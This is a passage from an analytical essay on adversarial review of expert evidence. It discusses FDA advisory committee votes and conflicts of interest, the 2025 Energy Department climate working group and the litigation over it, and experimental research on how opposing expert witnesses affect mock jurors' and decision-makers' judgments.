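The FDA's reviewers are well equipped to challenge a company's evidence because they can obtain the data on individual patients and redo the analysis, which a journal's referees rarely can. The committee members then hear both sides and need not defer to either. In the deramiocel vote, they sided with the reviewers against the company. The next day, the same committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment made by Replimune. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust after Makary* reports that the members voted 10 to 3 in favor of approval, although FDA reviewers had called RP1's main trial "not interpretable".

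At an advisory committee meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers do not cross-examine each other, and no committee member has the job of arguing against the drug. The contest is also unfair because the FDA's reviewers oppose the company, its officials pick the committee members and write the question, and its leaders then decide. Companies sometimes complain that their opponent is also the judge. For patients, it may be worse if the senior reviewers come to agree with the company, because then nobody at the meeting has to oppose the drug. This nearly happened with aducanumab.

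### The aducanumab meeting and its aftermath

Aducanumab, which the drug company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Biogen then analyzed a fuller set of data. In one trial, EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, ENGAGE, the high dose did not help.

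The FDA's committee on nervous system drugs met on November 6, 2020. Instead of two separate briefing documents, the members received a joint one from Biogen and the FDA, in which the agency's clinical reviewers supported the drug. The FDA's statistician disagreed, and his critique appeared in an appendix. The committee agreed with him:

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
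| Does EMERGE, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on June 7, 2021, but on different grounds. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug that changes some measurement, such as a blood level or a scan result, if the change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the FDA relied on the clearing of plaques. It had not asked the committee whether clearing plaques could justify approval, and an FDA official had told the members that the agency was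 not using the plaques in that way.

The FDA had rejected its advisers' conclusions before, as with the aspartame board in 1981. With aducanumab, it also based its approval on an argument that the advisers had no chance to contest. Three committee members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard. The conflict-of-interest rules had kept Knopman, a published critic of Biogen's analysis, out of the meeting because he had worked on one of the drug's trials.

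In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. By then the idea behind the approval had somewhat more support, because lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, had modestly slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. Lecanemab's results do not show that aducanumab worked, and the committee seems to have been right that Biogen's evidence in 2020 did not show it either.

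### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers recommendations from 2008 through 2015. The FDA departed from 22 percent of them, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. A 2023 study cited by KFF Health News seems to show the opposite pattern. In that study, the FDA agreed with 97 percent of yes votes but only 67 percent of no votes, so it was more lenient than its advisers in most disagreements.

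The two studies covered different years and may have counted decisions differently. The FDA often turns a drug down and approves it later, once the company has more data, so a researcher who counts first decisions will find the agency stricter than one who counts final outcomes.

High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. The agency has usually studied the data for months before a meeting, and members can see which way its reviewers lean from the briefing document. To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA planned to do before the meeting. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, did find the meetings extremely useful for officials who had not yet made a final decision, although he once suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting.

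### Conflicts of interest and appearances of conflict

Most committee members become temporary government employees while they serve, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to them. The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, generally bars them from a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of close family. A separate ethics regulation covers cases where a reasonable person might doubt a member's impartiality, for instance because the member has a close relationship with someone involved. The FDA calls this an appearance issue. GAO sets out how the agency handles each:

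| | Financial conflict | Appearance issue |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | The member or a spouse owns stock in the company or a competitor | The member has a close relationship with a party to the meeting |
| Permission to take part | Conflict-of-interest waiver | Appearance authorization |
| Grounds | The interest is too small to affect the member's work, or the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict | The government's interest in having the member outweighs the doubt about impartiality |
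| What the public learns | The type and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting | Nothing about the individual case |
| Number at 17 meetings of the opioid committees, June 2018 to May 2025 | 1 | 7 |

Out of 496 invitations to these 17 meetings, the FDA recused members 15 times. Its one waiver, in January 2025, went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5 percent of that member's investments outside real estate. The cancer drug committee had more conflicts, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers between June 2018 and the end of fiscal 2024, probably because many cancer specialists also work with drug companies.

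In 2007, Congress tried to reduce the number of waivers by capping the ratio of waivers to seats at meetings. According to GAO, the cap fell from 95 percent in fiscal 2008 to 75 percent in 2012. These must be percentages of the FDA's earlier waiver rate, since allowing waivers for 95 percent of seats would restrict almost nobody. Two studies found that waivers on drug committees became less common over this period, and the researchers linked the fall since late 2008 to the new law. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers stayed rare. From 2015 through 2024, between zero and almost 4 percent of meeting participants received one each year.

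The FDA relies on advisory committee members to report their own interests and doesn't check other sources, which its officials consider unreliable or not directly relevant. The public also can't see how the agency judges what members report. The FDA described a ten-step method in a 2008 guidance document, but withdrew the document in 2019 to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026. A 2012 law requires guidance on part of this process. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and, in the meantime, publish the method it uses for members and for guest speakers. The health department agreed, but GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

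### Whether financial ties predict votes

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) is the most detailed study of how committee members' financial ties are related to their votes. She collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011, and compared members with and without ties.

Committee members whose only ties were to the company under review had odds of voting in its favor about 1.5 times as high as members with no ties. For members who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. If a member with no ties votes in the company's favor half the time, these odds correspond to chances of about 60 percent and roughly 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

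These numbers don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because companies invite scientists who already like their approach to join advisory boards, and those scientists would probably have voted for the drug without being paid. A regulator should still avoid filling a panel with them, because a drug's early supporters are unlikely to find what is wrong with it. Members with several ties showed no clear bias, which suggests that specialists who work with many companies are a less risky choice for the FDA than one company's advisers.

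The FDA has paid less attention to members who represent patients and consumers. In October 2026, the same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, and Toni Mankowitz published a study of nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 committees between 2013 and 2022. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman 2026), a summary from the researchers' institution, reports that at nearly 40 percent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11 percent of the meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. On the committee for nervous system drugs, 89 percent of meetings included a consumer representative with ties to an industry-funded group.

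The results in the summary cover the representatives' ties but not their votes, so they cannot show that the representatives favored the companies. That would be hard to find out, because someone who lives with a disease that has no treatment may vote for an uncertain drug for reasons unrelated to who funds an advocacy group. But the ties often went undisclosed, and the FDA's forms do not emphasize them, so in some cases the agency may not have known about them.

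### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels in 2025

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, restricted employees of regulated companies from serving as committee members. In its announcement, the FDA called their membership a "cozy relationship". The change was narrower than it sounded because it exempted the industry representatives that the law requires, allowed rare exceptions for scarce expertise, and let company employees keep attending and presenting. On committees like those for opioids, the industry representative already had no vote.

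The FDA also held fewer advisory committee meetings, with seven between President Trump's return to office and September, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. George Tidmarsh, who headed the agency's drug center, told KFF Health News that meetings about individual drugs were redundant now that the FDA was publishing the rejection letters it sends to companies. He wanted committees to spend their time on broader questions, such as how to measure whether a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy works.

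Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a meeting lets outsiders give their views before the FDA decides, whereas a rejection letter explains the decision afterward. There is also no rejection letter when the FDA approves a drug on weak evidence, as critics think it did with aducanumab.

In March 2026, an unnamed senior FDA official made a stronger case against the committees, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. He said that meetings were slow and expensive, that companies arranged for sympathetic speakers, and that some members hadn't read the material or had financial conflicts. Three studies cited by GAO support the complaint about speakers. All three examined public speakers at FDA meetings and found that drug companies had paid for some speakers' travel or lodging. The official also said that the FDA had historically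 granted many conflict-of-interest waivers, which fits the years before 2008 better than the recent record.

The FDA held five events in 2025 that it called expert panels. At the July panel on hormone therapy for menopause, speakers gave short presentations but didn't deliberate or make a joint recommendation. Makary had already wanted to remove the boxed warning, the most prominent kind, from these drugs. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended, said that he had packed the panel with people who agreed with him and that the public had no chance to see the materials or comment. In November Makary announced that, "based on" the panel, the FDA would ask manufacturers to remove the warnings.

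Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who had resigned over aducanumab, argued in early 2026 that the FDA's recent expert panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act applies when the government asks people for advice as a group, not as individuals. The FDA says on its website that individual panelists may offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim think the agency chose this wording to stay outside the Act. They think a court could disregard this wording and treat the panels as advisory committees, because the panels are designed to resemble them. They also note that the law requires the FDA's drug committees to meet regularly, so the agency can't stop convening them.

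It's hard to tell who would win a lawsuit over the panels. The panelists spoke as individuals, which helps the FDA's legal position. But it also means that nobody had to answer anyone else's evidence, so the panels did little to check what officials already believed. Kanter thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough at stake to sue. She thinks even a successful suit might only force the FDA to hold them more openly.

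### The return of the committees in 2026

On April 30, 2026, the FDA held its first advisory committee meeting on a drug in nine months, to review two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. Members voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, for breast cancer, and 7 to 1 for a new use of Truqap, in prostate cancer. McKenzie, in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, quotes Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who attended without a vote. Singh said some of the discussion of camizestrant fixated on whether patients lived longer, although both the company and the FDA had explained that the trial was too small to tell. She isn't neutral, since she would have voted yes, but her account is some evidence for the official's complaint that members don't always understand the question.

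Makary resigned in May, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. He restored the routine use of committees and asked them about disputed decisions from Makary's time. In June a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The committee that met on deramiocel and RP1 in July had only four standing members left shortly beforehand, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. At least eight of the twelve people who voted on deramiocel must therefore have been temporary members. Companies and the public might not be able to identify temporary members until two days before a meeting.

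A different committee voted in July on peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favors. The FDA had barred compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, from using four of them because of safety concerns. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported before the meeting that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses. According to Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026), narrow majorities then recommended lifting the restriction on all four for uses such as wound healing and weight loss, although nobody had rigorously tested them for these uses.

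Seven people could easily decide a close vote, though the reports don't say how each of them voted. Under the conflict rules, a member who owned part of a peptide business that the vote could affect would need a public waiver. If the member had sold that stake the year before, the FDA might treat the matter as only an appearance issue, and the public would not learn how the agency resolved it.

On September 30 the FDA began a national search for new members, inviting both scientists and consumer representatives to apply (FDA, 2026). Candidates for the scientific seats had to be nominated by November 30 to get first consideration, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). Diamantas will probably not appoint the new members. He resigned effective December 4, and Kennedy chose Sara Brenner to replace him, according to Hindustan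 Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner*. Brenner was the agency's second most senior official from April 2025 to April 2026, a period when the committees rarely met. FDA regulations allow the commissioner and the health secretary to appoint members without going through the nomination process.

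## The US Energy Department's climate working group of 2025

The FDA's reviewers and committees challenge evidence that companies produce, but in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked five skeptics of mainstream climate science to write a critical review of the published research. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then cited their work when it proposed to repeal the legal basis for most federal limits on greenhouse gases.

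### The red team debate of 2017

The physicist Steven Koonin, one of the five and a former energy undersecretary under President Obama, had earlier proposed a more adversarial review. In April 2017 he called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a red team exercise on climate science, modeled on the military practice in which one team attacks a position and another defends it. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, invited him in a week later. According to The New York Times' *EPA chief wanted to debate climate science* (2018), Pruitt came to want the agency's science advisory board to organize public debates, possibly on live television.

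Pruitt planned to announce the debates in early November, just as 13 federal agencies published a report attributing almost all recent warming to human activity. John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, made him wait. On December 13 Pruitt's aides presented the plan to senior officials, and every White House office opposed it. The officials mainly feared a damaging spectacle that would distract from the cuts they were already making to environmental rules. Companies had also shown little interest. E&E News' *Pruitt's climate clash was declared dead. There's a Plan B* describes how Pruitt kept telling Congress and reporters that the idea was still under consideration, but the debates never took place.

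Scientists who opposed the plan said the research had already passed peer review. That argument is weak on its own, because referees rarely rerun the analysis. The scientists could have added that rival research groups in many countries have checked one another's climate results for decades, which outsiders cannot do with a company's private tests.

### Five authors and eight weeks

Wright assembled his group in late March 2025. Its members were Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on climate change in the United States.

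According to the preface to *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), Wright wanted a report that included evidence challenging the mainstream consensus. The group's five members agreed on condition that no official would edit their work, and they say the department kept to that condition. They began in early April and had until May 28 to deliver a draft, so they concentrated on topics they thought recent assessments had played down or left out.

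The department published the report on July 29. The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate, but argued that:

- climate models generally show too much warming in recent decades, and widely used scenarios overstate future emissions
- most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend
- warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and very aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good
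- American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

The EPA needed an argument about endangerment because of the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the agency to decide, based on the science, whether they endanger health or welfare. In 2009 the agency found that they do. This endangerment finding required it to regulate vehicle emissions and supported later rules for power plants.

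In its 2025 proposal to repeal the finding, the EPA made legal arguments and an alternative scientific argument that there was too little reliable information to keep it. According to *Regulatory Reset*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the scientific argument relied heavily on a draft that the group had submitted on May 27. The Energy Department's own reviewers had apparently not yet seen that version.

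### Whether the sea is rising faster

The department gave the public 30 days to comment. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University edited a reply by more than 85 scientists, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, which ran to over 400 pages. In their summary, Dessler and Kopp accuse the group of cherry-picking data and using faulty statistics or none. They also concede that they must have made errors of their own because they worked so fast.

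One dispute concerns sea level. Christy and colleagues wrote that US tide gauges "in aggregate show no obvious acceleration" beyond the historical average rate. A tide gauge measures the sea relative to the land beside it, so sinking land looks like rising water. The group corrected the readings from five gauges for this effect. At Galveston, Texas, the water rises 0.26 inches a year relative to the land, but the land sinks by 0.19 inches, so the sea itself rises by 0.07 inches.

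The correction helps a city understand why it floods, but subtracting a fixed rate of sinking from an average rate of rise cannot show whether the rise has sped up. Readers could judge acceleration only from the group's plots of the gauge records, and the group plotted four of the five. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2025) points out that the missing record, from St. Petersburg, Florida, shows a very clear acceleration.

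Dessler and Kopp object that the group ran no statistical test and did not discuss the many studies that have found acceleration in sea level rise, both at individual US gauges and in the combined record. A later analysis of 70 US gauges found that the rate rose from about 1.7 millimeters a year in 1900 to 4.3 in 2024 (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *New study finds rate of U.S. coastal sea level rise doubled*).

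A change like this is hard to see on a plot. If the rate increased steadily between those two values, the sea rose by about 370 millimeters in total, but the curve would be at most 40 millimeters (2.6 × 124 ÷ 8) from a straight line joining its ends. The water level at a single gauge can vary by more than that from month to month. "No obvious acceleration" may therefore fairly describe the four plots, but it is poor evidence that the rise has not accelerated.

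### Whether extreme rain is increasing

The group did its own calculation on heavy rain. For each of 29 stations on the Pacific coast, it took the 26 highest five-day rainfall totals in 130 years, the equivalent of one event every five years. Without a trend, these events should be spread evenly over the period, and the group saw no sign that they had become more frequent. In the Northeast, where it used three-day totals, it found that events clustered from 1995 to 2014 and then returned to the long-term average. It concluded that long, nationwide records do not support the claim that short bursts of extreme rain are becoming more frequent or intense.

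Dessler and Kopp reply that extreme rain across North America has very likely grown heavier since the 1950s, especially in the east. They say the group used too little of the available data and too few measures of extreme rain. The group's stations were on the Pacific coast and in the Southeast and Northeast, so its count omitted the Midwest despite the reference to nationwide records.

But the group made a good point about percentages based on small numbers. An earlier study of the Northeast had reported a 317 percent increase in days with more than six inches of rain between two 18-year periods, which was a rise from 6 events to 25 across 58 stations.

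The two sides also used different starting dates. Rain could have increased since the 1950s without showing a clear trend since the 1890s, in which case both would be right. A referee like Mazur could have made them agree on a region, a starting year and a measure, which would probably have narrowed the dispute. The period since the 1950s seems more relevant to endangerment because most human emissions have occurred since then, while the longer record helps show how much rainfall varies naturally.

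The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, took up the wider question because of the EPA's proposal. Their assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), drew on a public request for information, which brought in more than 600 peer-reviewed articles. The National Academies (2025) announced on September 17 that the evidence of current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute". Many of their conclusions contradict the group's, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. However, the National Academies produced another consensus assessment and did not rule on the group's arguments one by one.

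### The authors' defense

Two of the five welcomed the scientists' reply. Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that he had not yet read it in detail, but that it looked like the discussion he had hoped the report would start. Curry criticized the wider reaction in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), a post on her blog. She complained of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and professional societies, who she thought had offered very little serious criticism, and accused her field of enforcing a consensus.

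The preface offers a better defense, that the five never claimed to cover everything and deliberately looked for what other assessments had neglected. This partly answers the charge of cherry-picking, since a challenger has to select evidence, but it does not excuse drawing general conclusions from the selection. Wright also wrote in his foreword that the report "faithfully represents the state of climate science today". Team B had similarly planned a lawyer's brief and then presented it as a non-partisan evaluation.

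### The lawsuit and the released records

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had done the critics' technical work in the reactor hearing, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued the Energy Department and the EPA. They argued that the group was an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and had ignored the Act's rules on balance and openness. The department replied that the group's five members had only exchanged facts or information with an official, which the Act exempts. It also disbanded the group and said this made the case moot.

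Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected the exemption on September 17. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025) quotes him as writing that calling the report a mere literature review "borders on sophistry". Clark's *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (2025) reports that by December the government had stopped contesting the claim against the Energy Department, and that Young gave it two weeks to hand over the group's records.

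*Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy, 2026), a post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, describes the records. Philip Duffy worked on climate policy in the Biden White House, so he is not neutral, but he quotes the documents. Someone told the working group that its summary would support a new rule on vehicle emissions. One member hoped to supply enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 decision into question, and said the lawyers seemed to think they could win without the science.

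The department had defended the report by pointing to its internal review. The records show that the reviewers had about two days, one of them a Sunday, and that the official in charge expected the authors to reject most of the comments and told them so. Reviewers called 29 passages misleading, and the authors left 20 of them unchanged. Some of those decisions may have been right, but nobody required the authors to explain them in public.

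On January 30, 2026, Young ruled that the department had broken the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. Young refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online, and it stayed on the department's website. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that it had violated the Act. A few days before the ruling, the Democrats on the House science committee had claimed in *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) that the records proved the EPA had colluded with the group. Their claim and Young's finding could both be true, because the Act regulates advisory committees and does not forbid an agency from coordinating with another agency's advisers.

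### What the final repeal relied on

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it had dropped the scientific argument and argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not authorize vehicle standards in response to global climate change. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) quotes the rule's statement that this reading left the agency unable to resolve the remaining scientific controversies. In a footnote, the agency said it was not relying on the working group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters," according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

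The legal argument conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling that the agency does have this authority. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) calls the agency's attempts to get around that ruling "wholly unpersuasive", although its author once drafted a brief for the EPA's reading of the Act. But all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the court, while three of the dissenters remain, joined by three newer conservatives. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor and former Obama official, says in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) that the administration thinks it might now get five votes.

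The challenge to the EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding is before the D.C. Circuit. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on February 18, and a coalition that includes 24 states followed on March 19, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main briefs, as the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). On October 5 the court denied young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while they challenge it (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

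### Challengers, judges and the right to reply

The working group compares well with the earlier cases on access to evidence. Both sides could read the same published research, and the group posted data and code for its own calculations. The public could read the finished report, though it learned about the meetings only through a lawsuit. The report was not binding, so the EPA was free to drop it.

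The choice of challengers was less fair, because Wright appointed only people who doubted the consensus. Moynihan's defense of Team B applies here too, since an official looking for faults in a consensus has reason to ask its doubters. But Pruitt's debates would have included a team to defend the mainstream view, while in 2025 its defenders had to organize themselves and reply within a month.

No neutral party judged the result. Wright commissioned the report and vouched for it in the foreword, and the EPA, which wanted to repeal the finding, decided how to use it. Neither side could question the other's experts. The Department of Energy said in its request for comments, *Notice of availability* (2025), that it might use the replies to help plan future research, but it did not promise that anyone would answer them.

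The EPA had also based its proposal on the group's draft before outside scientists could respond. The scientists responded before the final rule, and their criticism may well be why the agency dropped the scientific argument. Dropping it also meant the agency didn't have to defend the group's claims in court, so the D.C. Circuit will probably not decide who was right about tide gauges or rainfall.

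## Experiments on opposing experts

The historical cases can't show whether setting experts against each other improves judgment, because they also differed in their judges, evidence and politics. Experimenters can hold these constant and change one feature at a time. Many have used mock trials with volunteers as jurors, and others have studied business decisions and scientific disputes.

### Hired experts scoring the same files

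Pham-Kanter's study of FDA votes could not show whether a company's money changes an adviser's mind or whether the company picks people who already agree with it. According to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studies of real court cases have the same limitation, because they find that expert witnesses are partial but do not show why.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides at random. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts took free training in two standard scoring tools and came back about three weeks later to do what they thought was real casework. A lawyer met each of them for about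 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. They all then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was fake.

The prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits. The largest effect in the study was d = 0.85, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80 percent of the defense experts would.

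The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a court might. In 29 percent of the pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. A judge who heard one of these pairs would probably conclude that the offender was hard to assess, even though much of the disagreement came from which side had hired each expert. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side moved further from an unbiased score.

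Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. Each participant supposedly worked for the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But when participants listed the most important evidence, those working for the defense leaned further toward evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 and barely reached statistical significance.

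Half of the participants also used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each explanation, and favored the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or their choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from the hiring side. Only one produced the bias, and asking people to consider alternative explanations did little or nothing to reduce it.

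In Murrie's experiment, the bias was smaller on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R, which is less standardized. This suggests that a regulator should set the scoring rules before experts know which side they are on. For an AI capability finding, counting successful break-ins leaves less room for bias than judging whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Whether an opposing expert helps jurors

An opposing expert can change a verdict without making it more accurate. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from CSAFE, a forensic research center at Iowa State University, describes an experiment in which Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave 1,716 people versions of a robbery trial. Some versions included a fingerprint expert for the prosecution, and some of those also included an expert for the defense.

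| What the mock jurors heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
| Prosecution's fingerprint expert only | 76% |
| Defense expert says that fingerprint comparison is subjective | 58% |
| Defense expert compared the prints and found the result inconclusive | 38% |
| Defense expert compared the prints and ruled out the defendant | 32% |

Experts who had redone the comparison had much more influence than the one who only criticized the method. But the researchers did not vary whether the prosecution's expert was right, so the experiment can't show whether jurors became better at telling good evidence from bad. A mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants has the same limitation. A defense expert who explained the limits of invalid testimony about hair samples led to more acquittals, but jurors might have become just as skeptical of valid testimony.

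Experiments that vary the quality of the science can test for this. Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist, reviews her own experiments of this kind in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one that she ran with Lora Levett in 2008, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defense's expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticized the defense expert's methods.

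Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, regardless of whether the defense's research was sound or whether the prosecution expert discussed methods. They had become skeptical of both experts. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three further studies with the same basic result. However, Kovera's review cites a later exception, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain why it undermined the other expert's conclusion.

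The defense in the 2008 experiment was in a similar position to a company with a well-run safety test. If the decision-maker distrusts everyone once two experts disagree, a good test helps the company little. When the evidence seems worthless, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has it, so the defendant should go free. A regulator might block the product if the company has to prove it safe, or let it through if the regulator has to prove it unsafe.

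### Cross-examination on the research

Lawyers often attack an expert's fees and credentials, which are easier to understand than the research. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested the effect when lawyers also question the research. They divided 192 undergraduates into 32 six-person juries, which listened to a recorded trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's colon cancer.

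Each side's expert had a study of rats. One study was peer reviewed and had a control group and realistic doses, while the other lacked peer review and a control group and used less realistic doses. The researchers varied which side had the better study. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their pay and credentials, and half the juries also heard questions about the flaws in the weaker study.

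The extra questions helped jurors distinguish the stronger expert from the weaker one. After deliberating, jurors who had heard the questions rated the stronger expert's credibility at 5.07 out of 6 and the weaker expert's at 3.52, a gap of 1.55 points. The other jurors gave ratings of 4.76 and 4.36, a gap of 0.40. The extra questions did not reduce the stronger expert's credibility.

The effect on verdicts is less clear. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point accuracy score. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the extra questions added 4.17 points, but the average scores after deliberation differed by only one point (17.5 and 16.5). In 19 of the 32 juries, the members did not agree on the verdict that the better study supported.

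The stronger expert also had it easier in the experiment than in a real contest, because nobody attacked that expert's research. A company's lawyer would attack a regulator's good studies as well as its bad ones, and jurors may find it hard to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. According to Kovera's review, well-informed questioning helped mock jurors notice a missing control group, but it didn't help them notice that a study measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave unreliable scores.

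Research on firearms evidence has also had mixed results. CSAFE reports that cross-examination did not consistently make mock jurors discount an examiner's conclusion. In *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025), cross-examination reduced jurors' certainty, which stayed lower after the examiner's own side asked how routinely courts admit such evidence. Routine admission doesn't make a method accurate, however, so the result doesn't show whether a good technical answer would have restored their certainty.

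### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Business researchers have studied assigned criticism since the 1970s, mostly by giving students a company's problem to solve. A devil's advocate attacks the proposed plan without offering another, while dialectical inquiry has someone present a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, much as Team B wrote a rival assessment. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled the published experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over the single expert.

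Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Among 120 business students working in groups, both methods produced better recommendations than consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Jasanoff's preference for negotiation over confrontation partly reflects this difference.

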